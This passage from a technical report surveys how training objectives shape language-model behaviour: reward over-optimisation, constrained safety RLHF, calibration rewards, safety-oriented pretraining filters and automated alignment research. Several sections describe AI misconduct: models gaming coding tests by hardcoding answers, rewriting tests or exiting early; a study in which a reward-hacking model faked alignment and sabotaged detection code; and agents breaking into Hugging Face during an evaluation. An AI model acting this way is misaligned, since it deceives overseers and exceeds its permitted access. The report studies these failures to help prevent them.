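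The usual remedy, a penalty on KL divergence, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence from the starting model and worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far a team can safely optimise depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

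$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Their argument treats training as a search for the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ independent answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ better than average. A data set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers. In their simplified model, it contains no information about any other answer, so it cannot support a gain much above $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$, however good the reward model is.

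This growth is so slow that going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. According to the formula, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes some data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

In these experiments too, a large reward model stood in for the human judges. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. If people tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, collecting more of their choices will teach the reward model that preference more accurately.

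Direct preference optimization (DPO) is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related losses. Correcting for answer length, which these methods tend to exploit, did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

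### Passing the check without doing the task

A reward from a program that checks the final answer is harder to game in this way. If the reference answer is 42, a longer or more flattering solution that ends in 41 still scores 0. But anything that makes the program return 1 earns the full reward, even if it isn't a correct solution.

In coding, the check is usually a set of tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the tests try it on three lists. A function that stores those three lists in sorted order and looks up the right one will pass. If the model can edit files and run commands, it may be able to rewrite the tests, or end the program with a success code before they run. All of these earn the same reward as a working solution.

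Reinforcement learning can make such a trick common after it has succeeded only a few times. If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by altering the tests, that attempt scores far above the average, so training makes the trick much more likely. On an easy problem, where honest attempts pass too, the trick has little or no advantage. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on problems the model can't yet solve. Designers can hide the tests, add more of them or block access to the files, but these measures stop only the tricks that someone has thought of.

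Gaming the tests can also affect behaviour unrelated to the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims, although the training rewarded neither. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

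After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. The researchers think that when the model wasn't told cheating was acceptable, it learned to associate cheating with misconduct in general. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks.

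In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Some developers leave a model's written reasoning out of the reward, because penalising bad plans could teach the model to act on them without writing them down.

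### A fixed penalty depends on the scale of the reward

To limit harm, a designer can measure it and subtract it from the reward. Suppose a model can give either of two responses to a request, and the harm penalty has a weight of 1.

| | Reward | Harm | Reward minus harm | Doubled reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Response B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Suppose an objective takes the reward for success and subtracts harm multiplied by a penalty weight of 1. Option A has a reward of 10 and a harm of 4, while option B has a reward of 7 and no harm, so B wins by 7 to 6. If someone doubles all the rewards, A wins by 16 to 14, although nobody has decided that harm matters less. To keep B ahead, the penalty weight must be above 0.75 with the original rewards and above 1.5 with the doubled ones. A constraint that harm must be zero selects B in both cases.

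A reward model's scores have no natural unit, so if a team retrains its reward model and the new scores are more spread out, the old penalty weight no longer has the same effect.

Setting the weight extremely high creates a different problem, because the penalty then dominates the objective and training often fails to find a good solution. *Cheap Thrills* (Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) describes this in networks that solve engineering tasks such as scheduling power stations. It compares several existing methods on a test problem with 50 equations that every solution had to satisfy. A fixed penalty left an average violation of 0.96, and a penalty that adjusted itself during training left 0.74, with much worse solutions overall. A method called DC3, which builds the equations into the network, left no measurable violation of them.

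DC3 can do this because its designers can write the requirements as equations. There is no equation for whether a paragraph of text is harmful, so a constraint on a language model usually needs a learned measure of harm.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They asked workers to judge the two qualities separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

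The workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The harm network learned from these labels as well as from the comparisons, so its scores are meant to be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. That gives the constraint a natural boundary at zero. The training problem is then

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

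where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness score and $J_C$ is the average harm score plus a margin chosen by the designer. To solve it, the team used the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as well as text, gives the rule for the weight as

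$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

with a step size $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1 and $J_C$ is 2, so the model is over the limit. The weight rises to 1.22 after one update and to 1.56 after another if $J_C$ hasn't changed. If $J_C$ were −2, the weight would fall to 0.82, and training would put more emphasis on helpfulness.

This rule deals with the problem of scale. If someone doubles the rewards in the earlier example, the model starts giving response A and exceeds the limit. The weight then rises until it passes 1.5, and the model goes back to giving response B.

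Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons between the two.

The adjustable weight explains only part of this result, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model, collected the prompts that got harmful answers, and added them to the training data. To test the weight directly, they compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less allowed too much harm, and weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight. A finer search might have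 found a fixed weight that did as well, but it would have taken more training runs and had to be repeated whenever the reward model changed.

### A limit on the average of a learned score

The team's first version of the constraint required every response to every prompt to have a harm score of zero or less. They found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. Under this limit, 99 responses with a score of −1 can offset one with a score of 50, because the average is −0.49. A model that occasionally gives a very harmful answer can therefore satisfy the constraint, just as a model that makes rare driving or diagnostic errors can have a low average loss.

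The constraint also depends on the harm network's accuracy. The network correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, so in the later rounds it got about one answer in seven wrong. Training can make such errors matter more, as it does with a reward model. If the network wrongly scores some harmful answers as safe, the language model can become more helpful by giving more of those answers while the measured harm stays within the limit.

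The fall to 2.45% is more trustworthy than a fall in the harm score would be, because people labelled the answers. But it applies only to the evaluation prompts and to conversations with a single question and answer. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds.

Later work has mostly tried to improve on the average limit or to enforce it with less computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which makes it harder for many mild answers to offset a terrible one. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, doesn't change the model's parameters and balances reward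 against harm as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead returns to a fixed penalty.

A statistical guarantee about a harm score is only as reliable as the score. If the harm network's training data didn't include a certain type of dangerous request, a stricter limit on the score won't make the model refuse requests of that type.

### Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

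Accuracy scores also don't measure whether a model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model that doesn't know the answer scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing one earns 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers compare models on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess, even when the training reward is different.

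Penalizing wrong answers does not encourage a model to abstain if abstaining receives the same penalty. ScaleRL, for example, gave −1 to any solution without the correct final answer, so a model that wrote "I don't know" would also have received −1.

Some false statements originate in pretraining. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well must make some errors about facts that follow no pattern. Their lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict the training text badly. Models therefore have to learn when to abstain during post-training,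 but right-or-wrong scoring at that stage trains them to guess.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The following table shows the expected score for a model that is 60% sure.

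| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the cost at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A model whose confidence in its answer is between 0.5 and 0.75 should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.75. Stating the threshold lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and be more cautious about drug doses. If the threshold is hidden, no single model does best at every level, and developers can reasonably disagree about which level is right. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, to adopt this scoring. They think another specialised test for false statements would have little effect while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

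A training reward can use the same formula, but starting with a high threshold may be a mistake. If a model is right 30% of the time and can't yet tell which answers are right, answering every question at $t = 0.9$ earns $0.3 - 0.7 \times 9 = -6$ points per question on average, while abstaining earns 0. The model may then learn to abstain before it learns anything else, much as a heavy collision penalty can teach an untrained driving model to stay parked.

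Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *PretrainRL* that models taught to say "I don't know" can become "lazy" and say it too often. They also object that abstaining conceals a gap in the model's knowledge without filling it. They instead continue pretraining on the right answers, with a DPO loss that lowers the probability of common wrong ones. On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 16% to 49%, compared with 39% from further next-token training alone.

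Knowing more is better than admitting ignorance, but the model still got half the questions wrong. Someone asking about a dose is safer with "I don't know" than with a wrong number, even though neither answers the question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A threshold forces the model to choose between answering and abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model give an answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their reward is

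$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it then equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being correct.

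A short calculation connects this reward to the threshold rule. Multiply the points in that rule by $1-t$, so that a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. Now let the model answer whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$, and average over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

and a wrong one loses $\tfrac{1}{2}q^2$. Doubling both gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Training on it therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, and users can decide afterwards how much confidence they require.

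The choice of formula matters more here than in pretraining. Cross-entropy and squared error both favour true probabilities, but replacing the squared term with a logarithm would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would do better to give an answer it knew to be false unless it had at least about a 65% chance of being right. Rewarding calibration alone has the same fault even with the squared term, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

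The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

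| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

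The added calibration term reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. When the team trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

When the model was trained with the correctness reward alone, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error in the table is 0.37, which is what a model would get if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer and was right 63% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had trained this model to state its confidence.

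The separate confidence model, a second network of the same size trained to predict whether the first one's answers are correct, is a stronger baseline. On HotpotQA it came close to the calibration reward. In mathematics it had the same calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it did worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two large models, while the calibration reward trains one model to both answer and estimate its confidence.

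Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty was much less effective than rewarding it for calibration. The model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when prompted this way, while the model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without reasoning about its uncertainty.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is uninformative. A model that said "62%" after every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The researchers therefore also measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. With the calibration reward, this happened 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is an improvement, but still a weak basis for deciding which medical answers need a second opinion.

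The model also remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When the team sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so the total exceeded 100%. The reward also requires a way to decide whether each answer is correct. For advice on a legal strategy or a hard diagnosis, that judgement may have to come from another learned model, which the language model can learn to exploit.

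## Safety built into the data or into the loss

Training a model with rewards or penalties for safety works only as well as the score measures safety. Some alignment researchers would therefore teach safe behaviour during pretraining, using plain cross-entropy on text chosen or written for the purpose. They reason that data matter more than the loss for safety as well as capability. If the right text can make a model capable without a special loss, it may also make the model safe.

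### The case for data alone

People on the web lie, threaten each other and act selfishly, so a model trained to match their text learns to imitate this behavior. Post-training makes the model less likely to do so but leaves it able to. The alternative is to write a huge body of text in which AI systems always behave well and train on it from the start. This training uses no reward, so the model cannot learn reward gaming from it.

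The proposal keeps realistic human behaviour in the data and labels it, while the loss remains plain cross-entropy. If everyone in the data behaved well, the model would learn nothing about the people it has to deal with. Suppose 10% of passages are harmful. Without labels, the model with the lowest loss writes harmful passages 10% of the time. If each passage begins with a marker that classifies it as harmful or harmless, the model with the lowest loss learns a separate distribution for each kind. A developer can then start every answer with the "harmless" marker.

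Text on this scale will contain labelling errors, and the model will learn those too. Supporters answer that several copies of a fairly reliable model can check one another. If each copy misbehaves 1% of the time, at least two out of three do so with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

This assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, much as AlphaFold 3 seems to get a few molecules wrong in nearly every attempt, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

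After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach abilities that few texts demonstrate, such as finishing a long software project, and this training could override what the model learned from the text. Supporters reply that developers could instead label good and bad attempts and train the model on them with a cross-entropy loss. That works only if someone can supply good attempts, which is hard for tasks that nobody has done before.

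### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues tested labels in the pretraining data of models with around 100 million parameters. These models wrote less toxic text than models trained on the same preferences only during fine-tuning. Labelling bad text also worked better than deleting it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate version with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. A language model then rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the context and risks. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The team turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues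 in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics as well.

After pretraining, every model received ordinary post-training that included refusals. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test whether harmless further training would weaken the refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

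| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, since a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse, but a five-point difference in one small model is weak evidence.

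In the last step, the team labeled harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random positions, with the markers amounting to 5% of the passage's length. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure considers several continuations and estimates how likely the marker is to come next after each. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities and chooses the most likely continuations from the rest. If four continuations have marker probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, it discards the last two. The procedure always keeps half, even if all of them are harmful, so it isn't a constraint in the sense used in this report.

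| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, with the search procedure | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues call the increase in the last column marginal for their own models. It is smaller than for the standard model, but without the search procedure the rate still rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. That is 80% of the way back to its level before safety training, compared with 88% for the standard model. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the lower rate before safety training. The labels also seem to have helped only through the search procedure, because the rate without it was no better than the 20.0% the team reached before adding labels.

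When the labels appeared only during post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, so including them in pretraining mattered. Pretraining with the labels gave about the same scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as ordinary pretraining. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful did not increase in the evaluation, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase.

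### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge. This matters for models with public weights because anyone can retrain them and the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge during training. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text about certain areas of biology and some without it.

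The filter first checks each document for terms on a list. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then select which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more matches, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

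The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Filtering reduced this knowledge about as much as the best post-training safeguards did, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and its effect was far more durable. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

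Those 300 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the original training data, so the test shows that a small amount of retraining doesn't easily restore the knowledge. It is weaker evidence about groups that can use far more computation. The unfiltered model was also weak, scoring about 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in the training data.

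O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt or came from a search tool. A company that runs its own model can check those inputs, but it can't check the inputs to copies that other people run.

### Removing single tokens

If a document filter removes a 1,000-token article because 50 tokens concern a forbidden subject, it also discards 950 harmless tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while reducing other abilities less.

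One way to filter a token is to leave it in the text but give its loss a weight of zero. An engineer could call this a change to the data or to the loss.

The effect grew with model size over a range of two orders of magnitude. For the largest model, token filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, meaning that the filtered model predicts such text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. The difference in loss is much smaller. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier for illustration, the removable part of the loss would be $7{,}000^{0.05} \approx 1.56$ times as large. But loss falls so slowly with added computation that closing this gap by scaling alone would take a great deal of computation.

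Filtering also worked with imperfect labels when pretraining used enough computation. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered models could still learn in post-training to respond appropriately to medical questions. The poor result for the safest web text in *Safety Pretraining* therefore seems less likely to be a general rule. A model may need some exposure to a subject to respond sensibly, but it evidently doesn't need the detailed knowledge.

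### The case against filtering for quality

Most data filters in use remove text that looks repetitive, badly written or uninformative, which has nothing to do with safety. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that, with enough computation, models do best when trained without filters of this kind.

Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the data, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. Models with 15 million parameters did better with four of the five filters than without any. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough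 training.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a model soon exhausts, so these experiments cover the case where computation is plentiful and text is scarce. With larger samples, a model needs more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text did better than text from one standard filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion.

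From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues project that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 1/2,000 of that amount, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. They made the projection in two ways. The first assumes four passes over the pool, which implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The second assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes. The projection is best read as a rough guide, because the two methods give about the same amount of computation but imply very different models, and both extrapolate from pools no larger than 10 billion tokens.

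The team even added documents with their words in random order, and large models (330 million parameters) eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. A scrambled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words go together. Plausible text with wrong content should do damage, such as many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check on four subjects, the team found that web pages supported the correct answer to a test question at least ten times as often as they contradicted it.

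### Quality and danger are different properties

A quality filter and a safety filter can make opposite choices about the same page. A quality filter would give a top score to a well-written paper on making viruses more infectious and reject a harmless page of scrambled words.

The two filters also have different goals: a quality filter should make the finished model better at predicting good text, while a safety filter should make the model worse at predicting one chosen kind of text. Mohri and colleagues measured only quality, using text loss and ordinary benchmarks, so their results are not evidence that safety filtering becomes unnecessary with scale.

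If anything, their explanation strengthens the case for it. They suggest that a large enough network can handle unrelated kinds of text in separate components, so that bad text doesn't interfere with good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model:

$$Y = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top X_i + \text{noise}$$

Here each task $i$ has its own inputs $X_i$, which don't overlap with those of the other tasks, and its own rule $u_i v_i^\top$ for its output. A model with enough capacity learns every rule exactly, while one with too little can't learn them all. If one of the tasks is dangerous, the larger model learns that one exactly too, so a developer can't rely on the unrelated data around it to prevent this.

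Leaving ordinary bad behaviour in the training data may even make that behaviour easier to correct. Mohri and colleagues cite Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025), who argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model clearer internal representations, which helps post-training remove toxic behaviour. This fits the finding that labelling bad text worked better than deleting it. It seems reasonable to label rude text but leave out weapon recipes, because a model should recognise and avoid rudeness, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon is itself dangerous.

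### Losses that remove knowledge

A developer who has already trained a model can't filter its pretraining data. Researchers have designed losses to suppress knowledge afterwards, and O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two of them. The first, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal features. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\underbrace{\lVert h - h_0 \rVert}_{\text{on ordinary text}} \;+\; c\,\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big)}_{\text{on dangerous text}}$$

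where $h_0$ holds the original model's features for a piece of text, $h$ holds the current ones, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The first term keeps the features the same on ordinary text. The second falls to zero when the features for dangerous text are at right angles to what they were. If $h_0$ is $(1, 0)$, features of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give a second term of 0.6 and features of $(0, 1)$ give zero. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of dangerous text so thoroughly that nothing useful remains.

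The second method adds latent adversarial training. At each step, an inner optimisation searches for a small change to the model's internal features that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model is then trained to behave well despite it. The two methods performed about equally overall, though the second tended to resist some kinds of adversarial prompt better.

A third approach, TAR, simulates retraining during training so that the model learns to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires a lot of computation and is delicate. Earlier tests had found that it gave limited resistance to real retraining and made the model less fluent.

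Models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models that relied on the post-training methods. A likely reason is that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin layer of behaviour, which more fine-tuning can quickly undo. A model trained on filtered data has no hidden ability to restore, so someone would have to teach it the subject from the beginning.

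Circuit breaking, which uses a special loss, still helped when dangerous information appeared in the prompt, a case filtering could not handle. The two methods worked well together, but no defence in the study, including their combination, withstood every test.

Developers also combine filtering with separate safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. They then trained two more models from the same starting point, one for general ability and one for safe behaviour, and trained the final model to imitate both. They planned to add filters for particular kinds of harm later.

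### Refusals that go deeper than the first words

Safety training can be shallow in another way. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Maini and colleagues, found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model learns to begin with a refusal but learns much less about how to continue an answer that begins any other way.

Safety training that only makes harmful openings less likely is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance of a harmful opening times the chance of continuing from it. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the chance of continuing at 0.95. The chance of a harmful answer is then about 0.001. If later training on harmless material raises the chance of a harmful opening to 0.3, the chance of a harmful answer rises to about 0.29. If safety training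 had also cut the chance of continuing to 0.1, it would rise only to 0.03.

Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first adds training examples in which an answer begins to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal, so the model is less likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started. It needs only new data and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second changes the loss used in later fine-tuning to keep the probabilities of the first few tokens close to those of the safe model. The effect of the first remedy can persist after the developer releases the model. The second protects the model only when whoever fine-tunes it chooses to use the modified loss, as a company that fine-tunes models for its customers might.

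### What automated researchers chose

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much broader search for training methods, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and false confidence. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, could choose both the data and the training method. Each attempt trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

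Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 56% used ordinary training on demonstrations and 28% used preference losses such as DPO. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers it gave under better conditions. Reinforcement learning was rare, probably because half an hour is too short for it. Most methods (63%) added a KL penalty or a share of ordinary training examples to protect general ability.

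For power-seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference training, while for flattery, nearly all trained the model on answers it had given when the user expressed no opinion. The agents' methods became more complicated over time, but complicated methods did not reliably score higher than simpler ones from the same stage of a search. Larger training sets rarely helped either.

The best methods improved on the untrained model in a held-out test for all ten problems. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, though even these models are small by current standards. Searching against several tests at once was essential. When the agents optimised for a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by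 12% on the other.

### Data or objective

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the data or the objective mattered more by repeating the flattery search on a 2-billion-parameter model, with restrictions on what the agents could change. The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the best method closed.

| What the agents could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, public data only | 6.0% |
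| Cross-entropy, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term for self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The KL term compares two copies of the model. The teacher sees a plain question, and the student sees the same question from a user who states a wrong opinion. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4, the divergence from student to teacher is

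$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$$

and it reaches zero when the student answers as if the user had said nothing.

The researchers conclude that the choice of objective was what mattered, and they present this as a case study of one problem in one model. The experiment may exaggerate the difference between the objectives. With enough answers sampled from the teacher, plain cross-entropy would have the same minimum as the KL term. The KL term may provide more information per example, which matters a lot when training lasts only half an hour. If so, it improves training efficiency more than the best achievable performance.

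The size of the improvement also depends on how the test scores are combined. The team used a geometric mean, which falls sharply when a method does poorly on any one test. With free choice of data, cross-entropy closed 37% of the gap on one test and 1.1% on another. Adding the KL term raised these to 61.9% and 12.9%. The geometric mean of these two scores rises more than fourfold, from 6.4% to 28.3%, while the ordinary average roughly doubles, from 19% to 37%.

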